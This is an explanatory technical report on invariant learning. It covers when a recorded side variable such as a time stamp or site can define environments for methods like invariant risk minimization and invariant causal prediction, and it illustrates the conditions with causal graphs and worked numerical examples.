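# When a metadata variable can serve as an environment label for invariant learning

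## Why invariant learning needs environments, and what a side variable is asked to replace

Invariant learning methods, used in statistics and machine learning, compare data from several environments to find predictors that keep working when circumstances change. An environment is a set of circumstances under which data were collected, such as a particular hospital, year or camera, and it determines the joint distribution of the features and the label. A stable feature, usually called an "invariant feature" in the literature, has the same relation to the label in every environment. Most authors take the direct causes of the label to be the stable features. A spurious feature predicts the label only through a relation that can change between environments.

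A common example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most training pictures show cows on green pasture and camels on sand, so a rule that sorts images by background colour works well but fails on a cow on a beach. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how training to zero error on such pictures tends to produce a network that applies the background rule to the majority and memorises the exceptions. More pictures in the same proportions would not help, because the background would still predict the animal, but variation between collections does help. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of one set of pictures in which 80% of the cows stand on pasture and another, from a different country, in which 90% do. The link between cow and grass is strong in both sets, but its strength differs, which marks it as spurious.

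Shuffling data, which is ordinary practice, destroys this information. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled theirs so that the training and test sets contain similar mixtures of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this brings the two sets closer together but discards information about what stays constant across writers.

### A running example

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three binary variables. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The feature X1 agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while the feature X2 agrees with it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% of the time in environment 2. Each environment supplies half of the data, so X2 agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled data. The numbers match Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images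 of digits. X1 stands for the digit's shape, which is the stable feature, and X2 for its colour, red or green, which is spurious.

With only the pooled data, the rule that makes the fewest errors follows colour and ignores shape. Colour is right and shape is wrong in 21.25% of examples, while the reverse is true in 11.25%. The colour rule is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, but its accuracy falls to 10% in a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A rule that follows shape is still right 75% of the time there.

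### Causal graphs

A causal graph helps show why one relation changes across environments and the other does not. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. The descendants of A are all the variables reachable from A by following arrows forwards. In the running example the graph is X1 → Y → X2, so shape (X1) is a parent of the label (Y) and colour (X2) is its descendant. The environment can be added as a variable E, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism it alters. Here it alters only the mechanism for colour, so the only arrow from E is E → X2.

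A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, association passes between A and C, and conditioning on B (looking only at cases with the same value of B) blocks it. If B is a collider, meaning a common effect as in A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless we condition on B or one of its descendants. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated across all cars, but among cars that fail to start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. Two variables are independent, given some set of others, when that set blocks every path between them.

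In the running example, the only path from the environment to the label is E → X2 ← Y, and colour is a collider on it. The environment and the label are therefore independent, and they remain independent given shape, so a given shape predicts the label in the same way in both environments. Conditioning on colour opens the path, whether or not we also condition on shape, so a red digit supports a different prediction in environment 1 than in environment 2.

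### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into a method for finding causes. They assume that the environments may change the features in any way, known or unknown, but do not change the label mechanism, which is the process that produces the label from its direct causes. Under this assumption, P(Y | causes of Y) is the same in every environment. The method tests, for each subset of the features, whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in every environment. It then returns the features that appear in every subset that passes.

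The set of true causes passes a test at level α with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, it contains the intersection of all passing sets, so with at least that probability the method selects no false causes. The method may also select no causes at all, as happens with a single environment: there are no other environments to compare, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify.

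For example, Peters and colleagues compared the activity of the gene YMR321C in ordinary observations and in experiments that knocked out other genes. Its activity varied clearly more in the knock-out data, so the empty set of causes failed the invariance test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two kinds of data was no longer significant, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

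How much invariance can reveal depends on what the environments change. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, a set of features passes exactly when it contains every parent of the label and none of the label's descendants. Such a set can include other features because, given its parents, the label is independent of everything it does not influence. Patel distinguishes two requirements for the environments, which must change the label's relation to its descendants and must also shift its parents. The running example meets only the first requirement, because the mixture of shapes is the same in both environments. The proportion of each label is also the same, so the empty set passes as well as shape, and invariant causal prediction would return no features.

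### Invariant risk minimization and the invariance penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that also works on pixels, where there is no list of candidate causes and testing every subset is infeasible. Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation, a function Φ that turns the raw input into features, such that a single classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every environment. Among these representations, it prefers the one with the lowest total loss. This preference lets it choose shape in the case where invariant causal prediction selects no features, because guessing without any features is also invariant but shape predicts better.

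The two methods also require different things to stay the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a cause produces the label, the label produces an effect, and the noise in both the cause and the label has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing the label on the cause gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing it on the effect gives about 0.95 and 0.98, and using both features gives coefficients that also change. Only the cause gives a fixed prediction rule, but the errors around that rule are larger in the noisier environment, so a test that requires identical errors would reject the true cause. Invariant risk minimization accepts it because it requires only that the best prediction stay the same. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that when the representation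 selects a subset of features and the loss is squared error, this criterion reduces to equal regression coefficients across environments. The drawback is that more sets of features may meet that condition than would pass a test of whole distributions.

The ideal version is hard to optimise, because each environment's constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a dummy scale w fixed at 1. It then minimises the sum, over environments e, of

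R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)²

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the weight of the second term. If scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the predictor pays for it. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Training with IRMv1 gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, reached 73.0% on the test.

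Lin and colleagues use a penalty that is easier to interpret. For a given set of features, they train one shared predictor for all environments and a separate predictor for each environment. The invariance penalty is the shared predictor's loss minus the loss of the separate predictors. It is zero if the features are stable, because the best predictor is then the same in every environment.

In the running example, the penalty that separates the stable feature from the spurious one is much smaller than the gain from using the spurious one, even with correctly labelled environments and unlimited data. The best shared predictor from colour has a cross-entropy loss of 0.610 bits per example. Separate predictors have losses of 0.722 in environment 1 and 0.469 in environment 2, or 0.595 on average, so the penalty on colour is about 0.014. The best predictor from shape has a loss of 0.811 in each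 environment and no penalty. Colour's loss is still lower by 0.20 bits, so λ must exceed about 14 before the shape predictor has the lower penalized loss. For shape to beat a predictor that uses both features, λ must exceed about 24.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical linear form of invariant risk minimization can miss the intended invariance on very simple problems, close to the ones that motivated it, and can then do worse on new environments than ordinary training. Invariant causal prediction quickly takes much more computation as features are added, because each one doubles the number of subsets. Both methods also need data already sorted into environments, and a better algorithm would not remove that requirement.

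### Pooled data fit two opposite accounts

Now suppose the environment labels are missing. Lin and colleagues give a second process for the same three variables, in which colour is the stable feature and shape is the spurious one. A fair coin toss sets the colour. The label then copies colour 85% of the time in every environment. Shape copies the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2, which is 75% when the two are pooled. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each feature matches the label.

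| Which features match the label | Shape stable, env. 1 | Shape stable, env. 2 | Colour stable, env. 1 | Colour stable, env. 2 | Pooled, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 60.0 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 63.75 |
| Shape only | 15.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Colour only | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 21.25 |
| Neither | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The two processes differ in the single-environment columns but have the same pooled column. No amount of pooled data can distinguish them, because they agree on every probability that such data could estimate. With environment labels, the penalty applies to whichever feature is unstable, colour or shape.

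Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalizes the example. It covers any distribution P(X, Y) pooled from several environments, with stable features Xv and spurious features Xs, where P(Xs, Y) is not zero. For any such distribution, a different choice of stable and spurious features, with suitable noise variables, generates exactly the same P(X, Y), and at least one of the new "stable" features was spurious in the original.

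The proof rests on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order. In the simplest case, with a single stable feature, the proof lets the old spurious features play the part of the stable ones and writes

P(Xv, Xs, Y) = P(Xs) · P(Y | Xs) · P(Xv | Y, Xs).

Each factor then has to become a causal mechanism, meaning a function of its inputs and some independent noise. The standard method is to draw a number η uniformly between 0 and 1 and apply the inverse of the target cumulative distribution function to it. In the running example, if colour is 0, the label is 0 when η is at most 0.85 and 1 otherwise. If colour is 1, the threshold is 0.15 instead. The label then matches colour 85% of the time, as in the pooled data. A second uniform number produces shape from the label and colour in the same way. When there are several stable features, the proof exchanges only one of them for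 the spurious ones.

This construction matches the pooled distribution but does not specify how the rival process varies between environments. To complete it, we can keep the rival label mechanism fixed and let the last factor vary between environments around its pooled average, as the 80% and 70% do in the example.

Statisticians do sometimes infer the direction of causation from a single dataset. Peters and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for this, including patterns of conditional independence, non-Gaussian noise, and nonlinear relations. Conditional independence doesn't help in the running example, because shape and colour are independent given the label under both processes. The other kinds work by restricting which mechanisms are possible, for instance to linear functions with non-Gaussian noise. The theorem allows any function, so such a restriction is extra information that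 the analyst has to add to the data and defend.

Methods that do without environment labels rely on such assumptions, often tacitly. To test this, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test environment. EIIL, which uses a first, biased model to guess the environments, reached 67.2% test accuracy on Colored MNIST but 17.8% on MCOLOR. Ordinary training reached 14.5% and 80.1%, because it follows the stronger predictor, which is the stable one only on MCOLOR. Invariant risk minimization, which had the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. Results on two artificial datasets cannot show how often such failures occur on natural data, but they do show that success on one dataset does not imply success on the other.

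### What a side variable has to supply

Pooled features and labels do not determine which feature is stable, so Lin and colleagues propose also using a side variable Z, a quantity recorded with each example. Typical candidates are time stamps, the coordinates of a satellite image and annotations attached to a photograph. Their method divides the examples into environments according to Z alone and looks for the division that makes the invariance penalty largest.

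Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. They add that splitting on an arbitrary variable may create differences but destroy the invariance being sought. Lin and colleagues therefore place two conditions on the side variable. The preserving condition requires that, given the stable features, the side variable provides no further information about the label. The distinguishing condition requires that, for every spurious feature, some split on the side variable changes that feature's relation to the label.

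## First condition: the label must depend on its causes in the same way at every value

Let Xv stand for the stable features. The preserving condition is the conditional independence Y ⊥ Z | Xv, which means that among examples with the same stable features, the label has the same distribution at every value of the side variable Z. If Z is the year of collection in the running example, shape must match the label 75% of the time in every year. The proportion of each shape and the link between colour and label may both change from year to year.

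Lin and colleagues write the condition as H(Y | Xv, Z) = H(Y | Xv). The conditional entropy H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once A is known, and it is also the lowest cross-entropy loss that a predictor based on A can reach. The equation therefore means that adding the side variable Z to the stable features Xv does not lower the best achievable loss. This is equivalent to requiring that Y be independent of Z given Xv, because Z leaves the conditional entropy unchanged only when that independence holds.

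The comparison is informative only at feature values that occur with more than one value of Z. Suppose that one hospital treats only children, another treats only adults, and age group is a stable feature. Age group then determines the hospital, so the hospital adds no information and the equation holds even if the two hospitals' patients have very different outcomes. Patel notes more generally that invariance is meaningful only where the environments overlap.

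### One equation covers every split

Lin and colleagues' method searches over ways of dividing the data, so the condition must hold for every function ρ(Z) that might define environments. They prove in two steps that the single equation for Z is enough.

1. ρ(Z) contains no information that Z lacks, so H(Y | Xv, ρ(Z)) ≥ H(Y | Xv, Z), and the right-hand side equals H(Y | Xv) by assumption.
2. Learning ρ(Z) on top of Xv cannot increase uncertainty, so H(Y | Xv, ρ(Z)) ≤ H(Y | Xv).

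Together, the two inequalities imply equality. If a time stamp meets the condition, so do the month, the weekday and any split into "before" and "after". The method also allows soft assignments, where an example belongs 70% to one environment and 30% to another. This is equivalent to drawing the environment at random with probabilities that depend only on Z. Such a draw adds no information about the label, so the same argument applies.

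A variable can fail the condition even when a coarser version of it meets the condition. Suppose that different staff label the images at weekends and make more mistakes, while the share of weekend work is the same every year. The year then meets the condition, but the full time stamp does not. If Z fails, some division of its values into two groups also fails, and a search for the division with the largest penalty is likely to find it. An analyst who trusts only the year should therefore supply only the year, not the full time stamp.

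The proof covers functions of Z alone. A split that also uses the label can reverse the result. In the running example, suppose we divide the pooled data by whether shape matches the label. Shape then determines the label within each group, so the separate predictors have no loss and the penalty on shape equals its entire loss on the pooled data, 0.811 bits. Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both groups, so it has no penalty. Lin and colleagues prove that the condition fails whenever a function of Z can reproduce either the label or an index that identifies each example. They count EIIL as such a case because it assigns a free weight to every training example.

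An exact time stamp can come close to such an index in a finite dataset. If each example has its own time, a flexible enough function of time can pick out the examples where shape and label disagree, even though time has nothing to do with the label. Lin and colleagues divide the data with a small network of 32 hidden units and use two environments by default, which limits how fine the division can be.

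### Why a variable that the label does not influence can serve

Peters and colleagues give a rule for data generated by a structural causal model. If an analyst splits the data on any variable that is not a descendant of the label, or on any function of that variable, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes is the same in every part. Time order is often enough to rule out descendants, because a quantity fixed before the label was determined cannot be one.

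The rule follows from the local Markov property: in a causal graph, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. To see why this holds for the label, write

Y = g(Xv, ε)

where g is a fixed function and ε is the noise, meaning everything else that affects the label. The model assumes that ε is independent of the noise in the other variables. Now take a variable U that is not a descendant of Y. Its value depends on its own noise and on the noise of its ancestors. Since Y is not one of those ancestors, ε never enters. The same is true of the stable features, so ε is independent of U and Xv taken together. Once we fix Xv at a value x, the label is g(x, ε), and fixing U as well leaves the distribution of ε as it was. Hence P(Y | Xv = x, U = u) = P(Y | Xv = x) for every u.

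The argument assumes that the conditioning set contains all direct causes of the label. An omitted cause becomes part of ε, which may then depend on U or on the recorded causes. Peters and colleagues show that this assumption can be weakened, because an unrecorded cause behaves like ordinary noise if it is independent of the recorded causes and has the same distribution in every environment.

Peters and colleagues' study of educational attainment shows how much the results depend on this assumption. The data cover 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools, with attributes such as test scores, family income and whether the parents finished college. The label is whether the pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles, and tested all 8,192 subsets of the attributes. They accepted 1,565 subsets, but not the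 empty set. Only two attributes had confidence intervals that excluded zero. A high test score raised the chance of a degree, and a father without a college degree lowered it.

Distance to college comes before the degree, so the degree cannot influence it. But the label could still depend on distance among pupils with identical records. Families who value education might choose to live near a college and also encourage their children to attend one, or a short journey might make a degree cheaper in a way that family income does not capture. The many accepted subsets are some evidence against a large effect of this kind, but not strong evidence, because the test compares the errors of one pooled model between the two groups and can miss differences that leave those errors alike.

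The rule also does not guarantee that a split will be informative. Peters and colleagues leave open how many of the causes such splits can identify.

### Graphs that keep the condition and graphs that break it

Lin and colleagues advise choosing a side variable such that the stable features block every path between it and the label. The table applies this advice to small graphs. In each graph, X1 is the stable feature and causes Y, X2 is spurious, and H is unrecorded.

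| Arrows involving Z | Path between Z and Y | Preserving condition |
|---|---|---|
| Z → X1 | Z → X1 → Y, blocked by X1 | holds |
| Z ← X1 | Z ← X1 → Y, blocked by X1 | holds |
| Z ← H → X1 | Z ← H → X1 → Y, blocked by X1 | holds |
| Z → X2 ← Y | collider at X2, blocked while X2 is left out | holds |
| Z → Y | direct arrow, open | fails |
| Z ← H → Y | fork at H, open because H is unrecorded | fails |
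| Z → X1 ← H → Y | collider at X1, opened by conditioning on X1 | fails |

**A direct effect on the label.** *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) gives the example of searching for the causes of a disease using data from several countries. Patients with the same risk factors are much more likely to have a bad outcome where health care is poor, so the country affects the outcome through something other than the risk factors.

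Whether an effect counts as direct depends on what the dataset records. If health care quality is one of the features, the effect of country on the outcome through health care is indirect, and conditioning on that feature blocks it. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) faces the same issue when it splits countries by continent to study the total fertility rate. It considers several candidate graphs, and continent is a valid environment variable in those where it has no direct influence on the rate. It is easy to accept that the fertility rate does not determine the continent, but much harder to defend the assumption that continent has no direct influence, because the recorded predictors must then account for every difference between continents that matters for fertility.

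**A hidden common cause of the side variable and the label.** Suppose that images of digits come from two equally common kinds of office. Well-funded offices employ careful annotators, whose labels match the shape 90% of the time, while poorly funded offices employ hurried ones, whose labels match it 60% of the time. The pooled rate is 75%, as before. A new scanner produced 80% of the images from well-funded offices and 20% of those from poorly funded offices, and an old scanner produced the rest. If Z is the scanner, the label matches the shape in 84% of images from the new scanner (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%) and 66% of those from the old one.

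The scanner does not affect the labels, but Z still fails this condition because it carries information about funding. Recording the funding or the annotator as a feature would fix this.

A stable feature can be a collider. For example, a hospital's policy and the severity of a patient's illness may both influence whether the patient is treated, and severity also affects recovery. Treated patients from a hospital that seldom treats are likely to be sicker than treated patients from other hospitals, so the hospital predicts recovery even at a fixed treatment. This happens even if a lottery assigned patients to hospitals. The comparison with instrumental variables later in the report works through this case with numbers.

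### Whether the side variable must be exogenous

Many papers assume that the environment variable is exogenous, meaning that nothing in the system causes it. Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, make this assumption, following earlier work. The preserving condition does not need it. The derivation from the local Markov property used only the fact that the side variable is not a descendant of the label, and a variable can have many causes without the label being one of them.

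For example, suppose a clerk sorts images of digits into two batches by shape, putting 80% of the 0-shapes in batch A and 80% of the 1-shapes in batch B. Shape causes the batch, so the batch is not exogenous. The label is 1 in 35% of the images in batch A and 65% of those in batch B. Among images of the same shape, however, the label distribution is the same in both batches, because shape matches the label 75% of the time in each. The condition holds as long as the clerk ignores the label and anything other than shape that affects it.

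The batches' different label proportions are also useful, because they make the empty set fail the invariance test. Invariant causal prediction can then return shape, which it could not do in the original example. The batch does not affect any feature, and it does not need to. The 2017 paper on nonlinear models states explicitly that it does not assume the environment has a causal effect on the predictors.

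*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) looks for indirect as well as direct causes of the label. It assumes exogeneity in its main text but notes that all but one of its results also hold under the weaker assumption that the environment is an ancestor of the label. That assumption still excludes the batch, which is an effect of shape and does not influence the label.

An exogenous variable avoids two of the failures above. Because it has no causes, it cannot share a hidden cause with the label or be the label's descendant. It can still affect the label directly, and a stable feature can still be a collider. Study design can sometimes ensure exogeneity. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) describes environments as groups, such as sites, experimental regimes or time periods, that the study design fixes in advance. Hospital is exogenous if a lottery assigns patients to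 hospitals, but not if patients choose their own.

Nguyen and Sabuncu also need exogeneity to prove a lemma. If a set of features passes the invariance test, the lemma says that the set still passes when we keep only the features that are descendants of the environment but not of the label. They use this to show that their search recovers all direct causes of the label when the environment influences each of them. The batch example shows why the lemma needs exogeneity. Shape passes the test but is not a descendant of the batch, so removing it leaves the empty set, which fails.

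### When the side variable is itself a cause of the label

Lin and colleagues state that the side variable cannot be a direct cause of the label. Peters and colleagues say that the variable used to split the data may be one. The two statements are compatible because they condition on different sets of variables.

For Lin and colleagues the side variable stands outside the features. If it causes the label directly, then the stable features are not a complete list of the causes, and the side variable supplies what is missing. Peters and colleagues condition on all the direct causes. If the splitting variable is one of them, it belongs to the conditioning set, and the condition becomes

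H(Y | Xv, Z, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xv, Z).

This is always true, because someone who already knows Z learns nothing from a function of Z.

Adding Z to the features therefore makes the condition hold, but the same identity holds for any other features in place of Xv, so every set of features that includes Z also satisfies it. The side variable then no longer separates stable from spurious features. In the running example, a predictor that uses colour and the environment label has a loss of 0.595 bits and no invariance penalty, while shape has a loss of 0.811 bits. The colour predictor therefore has the lower objective at every value of λ, although it fails once the colours are reversed.

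Peters and colleagues expect their method to have more power when the splitting variable is not one of the causes, which fits this calculation. Splitting on a cause still leaves some power if the model is restricted. For example, a linear model with distance as a feature must have the same slope above and below 10 miles, and data can contradict that. This power comes from the restriction, which the analyst has to defend.

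A model that uses the year as a feature also has no basis for predicting the label in the next year, because it has learned only how the label behaved in past years. Where the data permit, it is better to use two side variables. For example, if the hospital affects the label directly, it can be used as a feature while the year defines the environments. This requires that the year give no further information about the label once the stable features and the hospital are known.

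### What a violation costs

By Proposition 1 of Lin and colleagues, if some split makes separate predictors on the stable features better than a shared predictor by more than a fixed amount C′, then some other set of features has a lower penalized loss than the true stable set. Their method therefore discards at least one stable feature.

The proof compares the stable features with the largest set of features that no split can make unstable. That set has no penalty, and its loss is at most H(Y), the uncertainty about the label without any features. The penalty on the stable set is at least λ times a quantity proportional to C′, so when λ is large enough, the stable set has the higher loss.

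Even a small violation can matter, as a change to the running example shows. Suppose an office changes its labelling guidelines between the two environments, so that shape matches the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. Colour behaves as before, and the pooled rates do not change. The penalty on shape is now about 0.010 bits, against 0.014 for colour. The three simplest choices compare as follows.

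| Features used | Loss (bits) | Invariance penalty (bits) | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 25 | Total at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 | 0.0097 | 0.908 | 1.053 | 1.295 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.0144 | 0.754 | 0.969 | 1.329 |
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Colour beats using no features until λ reaches about 27, and it beats shape until λ reaches about 43. Above 27, using no features beats both, so the method does not select shape at any λ, although shape is far more reliable in a test environment where the colours are reversed. When the condition held, shape beat colour once λ exceeded about 14. Raising λ is the usual response to a model that still relies on spurious features, but here it only moves the method from colour to an uninformative guess.

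Lin and colleagues observed a large loss of this kind in a simulation where the label agreed with the sign of the stable feature 80% of the time and the strength of the spurious relation depended on location. With location as the side variable, their method averaged 78.8% accuracy over four test environments and 77.3% in the worst one. With the features X instead, the average fell to 59.9% and the worst case to 26.0%. They attribute the drop to the spurious feature in X, which carries information about the label beyond what the stable feature provides. The violation was severe and the setting artificial, so the result is little evidence of how mild violations behave in practice.

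Invariant causal prediction fails more safely. Peters and colleagues show that if the true causes no longer pass the test, often no set passes and the method returns nothing, which is uninformative but not wrong. Sometimes a wrong set passes. They also show that, under additional assumptions, another passing set then contains only ancestors of the label. The method may therefore name an indirect cause instead of a direct one, but with high probability it does not name an effect of the label. A penalty method, by contrast, always returns some predictor.

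### Allowing the label mechanism to change in a few environments

A side variable such as site may meet the condition at most of its values and fail at one or two, perhaps because a single hospital codes diagnoses differently. Peters and colleagues describe a test that allows for this. The analyst assumes that the label mechanism differs in at most V environments, but doesn't need to know which ones. A set of features passes if the label's distribution given those features is the same in all but at most V environments.

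With ten hospitals and V = 2, for instance, there are 56 collections to test: all ten hospitals, the ten collections that leave out one, and the 45 that leave out two. The analyst rejects a set of features only if all 56 tests reject it. One of the 56 collections contains only unaltered hospitals. The test on that collection rejects the true causes with probability at most α, so the whole procedure also rejects them with probability at most α. The guarantee against false causes therefore holds without any correction for the number of tests.

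The relaxation reduces the power to reject wrong sets. A spurious feature now passes whenever its relation to the label is constant in eight of the ten hospitals. With two environments and V = 1, every set passes, because a single environment is always consistent with itself. The relaxation therefore helps only when the side variable yields many environments and the spurious relation changes in more than V of them.

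Lin and colleagues' invariance penalty makes no such allowance. If shape matches the label 75% of the time at nine of ten equally large sites and 60% at the tenth, the penalty on shape is about 0.007 bits, half the penalty on colour in the running example. An analyst can remove the differing site beforehand, but only if they know which one it is.

Tolerating a few altered environments also does not help when the mechanism drifts a little at every value, as it might over years of changing medical practice. The 2024 paper on local models goes further and allows the parameters that link the label to its causes to differ between environments. Its method is meant to find every feature that is a cause in at least one environment. Knowing the causes in such data does not give a single prediction rule, because the correct rule differs between environments.

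## Variables that the label itself influences

The rule from Peters and colleagues allows a split on any variable that the label does not influence. Many recorded variables do not meet this condition. A billing code may depend on the diagnosis, and a clinic may choose the scanner according to how ill the patient seems.

When the label Y influences the side variable Z, a causal path runs from Y to Z. Only conditioning on a variable along that path can block it, and every such variable is an effect of Y. Stable features are causes of Y, so conditioning on them cannot block the path, and the preserving condition fails unless separate influences happen to cancel exactly. Recording more causes of the label does not help here, although it can repair a split that fails because of a hidden common cause.

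### A column that copies the label

In the pooled data of the running example, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. Suppose a clerk who knows the label types it into each file name and gets it wrong for one image in five, regardless of shape or colour. The table shows how the typed label divides the images with shape 1, as shares of those images.

| | Column is 1 | Column is 0 |
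|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |
| Label 0 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Chance of label 1 | 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92 | 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43 |

The same shape supports very different predictions in the two groups, so the preserving condition fails. For images with colour 1, the chance of label 1 is 0.68 / 0.71 = 0.96 in one group and 0.17 / 0.29 = 0.59 in the other. The results are symmetric for images with shape 0 or colour 0.

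The penalty is the loss of one shared predictor minus the loss of separate predictors for each group. We calculate the separate loss from the uncertainty that remains in each group, which is 0.391 bits for a chance of 0.92 and 0.985 bits for a chance of 0.43. Weighted by group size, the separate predictors on shape have a loss of 0.65 × 0.391 + 0.35 × 0.985 = 0.599 bits. The shared predictor has a loss of 0.811 bits, so the penalty on shape is 0.212 bits. For colour, the separate predictors have a loss of 0.71 × 0.253 + 0.29 × 0.978 = 0.463 bits and the shared predictor has a loss of 0.610 bits, so the penalty is 0.147 bits.

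| Features used | Loss of shared predictor (bits) | Penalty, split on the column | Penalty, genuine environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 | 0.212 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.147 | 0.014 |
| Shape and colour | 0.511 | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| None | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0 |

A large enough λ makes shape the best choice with the genuine environments, but no λ does when the column defines the environments, because the predictor that uses both features then has the lowest loss and the lowest penalty.

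When Z depends on the label alone, the penalty on a set of features X equals H(Z | X) − H(Z | Y). The second term is the same for every set of features (0.722 bits here), so the penalty depends only on how well the features predict Z. Features that predict the label well also predict Z well, because Z is a noisy copy of the label. Adding a feature can never raise H(Z | X) or the prediction loss, so the full set of features minimises the penalised objective at every λ, not only for the numbers used here. The penalised method therefore chooses the same features as ordinary training.

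Large differences between groups do not show that a split is valid, though this is an inference from these figures rather than a published result. The column produces a penalty on colour ten times as large as the genuine environments do, so a search for the split with the largest penalty will favour the column if both are available. Even if the search could use all four combinations of column and environment, the penalty would be 0.158 on colour and still 0.212 on shape. Lin and colleagues advise supplying as much side information as the preserving condition allows. That condition matters because, as the calculation shows, one bad column can undo the benefit of a good one.

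### Effects of a spurious feature

A side variable can also be an indirect effect of the label. Suppose software sorts the images into two folders by colour and misfiles 20% of them. The folder then matches the label 71% of the time (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20). Among images with shape 1, the chance of label 1 is 0.88 in one folder and 0.55 in the other, so the penalty on shape is 0.099 bits. The penalty on colour is exactly zero, because the folder adds no information about the label once the colour is known.

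Colour, the spurious feature, now looks perfectly stable, and shape, the stable feature, does not. Invariant causal prediction also incorrectly identifies colour, an effect of the label, as a cause of it. Colour alone and colour with shape both pass the method's test, while shape alone and the empty set fail, so colour is the only feature common to all the passing sets.

Whether the preserving condition holds depends on the direction of the arrow between folder and colour. If each folder held the output of a different scanner, and the scanner tinted the images, the arrow would run from folder to colour and the condition would hold. Folder and colour could be equally correlated whichever way the arrow runs, so the analyst has to know how the images ended up in their folders.

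### Selection on the label

The label sometimes determines which group an example joins. A study might recruit most of its patients at one clinic and most of its healthy volunteers at another. If the two clinics enroll equal numbers, and 80% of people at the first are ill but only 20% at the second, the clinic variable has the same relationship to the label as a copy of the label with 20% of its entries flipped at random.

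Unequal label proportions alone are not enough to identify the problem. The batches that a clerk sorted by shape also had unequal proportions, yet that split met the preserving condition.

The label can also affect which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a site keeps every image with label 1 and discards three quarters of those with label 0. The share of retained images with label 1 then rises from 75% to 92% (0.75 / 0.8125) among those with shape 1, and from 25% to 57% among those with shape 0. If every site discards images at this rate, shape has the same relation to the label everywhere. The preserving condition holds within the retained data, but a predictor trained on that data overstates the chance of label 1 in the wider population.

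If only one site discards images based on their label, the condition fails, even if the label did not influence the site, as when a lottery assigned images to sites before anyone labelled them. Both the site and the label affect whether an image is retained, so retention is a collider, and a dataset of retained images conditions on it. The rule from Peters and colleagues holds for the population that the causal model describes, but a side variable that comes before the label can still fail the condition in a sample filtered by label.

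Suppose the two sites are the two environments of the running example, and only the second discards images. Each site supplies half of the retained data. The penalty is 0.056 bits on shape and 0.041 on colour, even though the link between colour and label really does differ between the sites. Colour also has the lower loss (0.584 against 0.762), so it scores better than shape at every λ. An analyst who knows the discard rate can remove the distortion by giving each retained label-0 image from the second site a weight of four.

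### Inferring groups from features and labels

Some methods deliberately create a partition that depends on the label. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) propose one such method, EIIL, in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It needs no side variable.

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Give each training example a free number q between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to group 1. Adjust these numbers until the IRMv1 penalty of the frozen model, summed over the two groups, is as large as possible.
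3. Assign each example to a group at random according to its q, and train a new model from scratch with an invariant learning method.

In the running example, the reference model predicts from colour. The IRMv1 penalty depends on how the loss changes when the model's predictions are scaled up. Scaling them up lowers the loss on images whose colour matches the label and raises it on the others. The penalty is largest when step 2 separates these two kinds of image, so group 1 contains the 85% whose colour matches the label and group 2 contains the other 15%.

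This mirrors the earlier split by whether shape matches the label. Here colour has a penalty equal to its whole shared loss, 0.610 bits, and shape has none. Shape becomes the best choice once λ exceeds about 0.6, compared with about 24 for the genuine environments.

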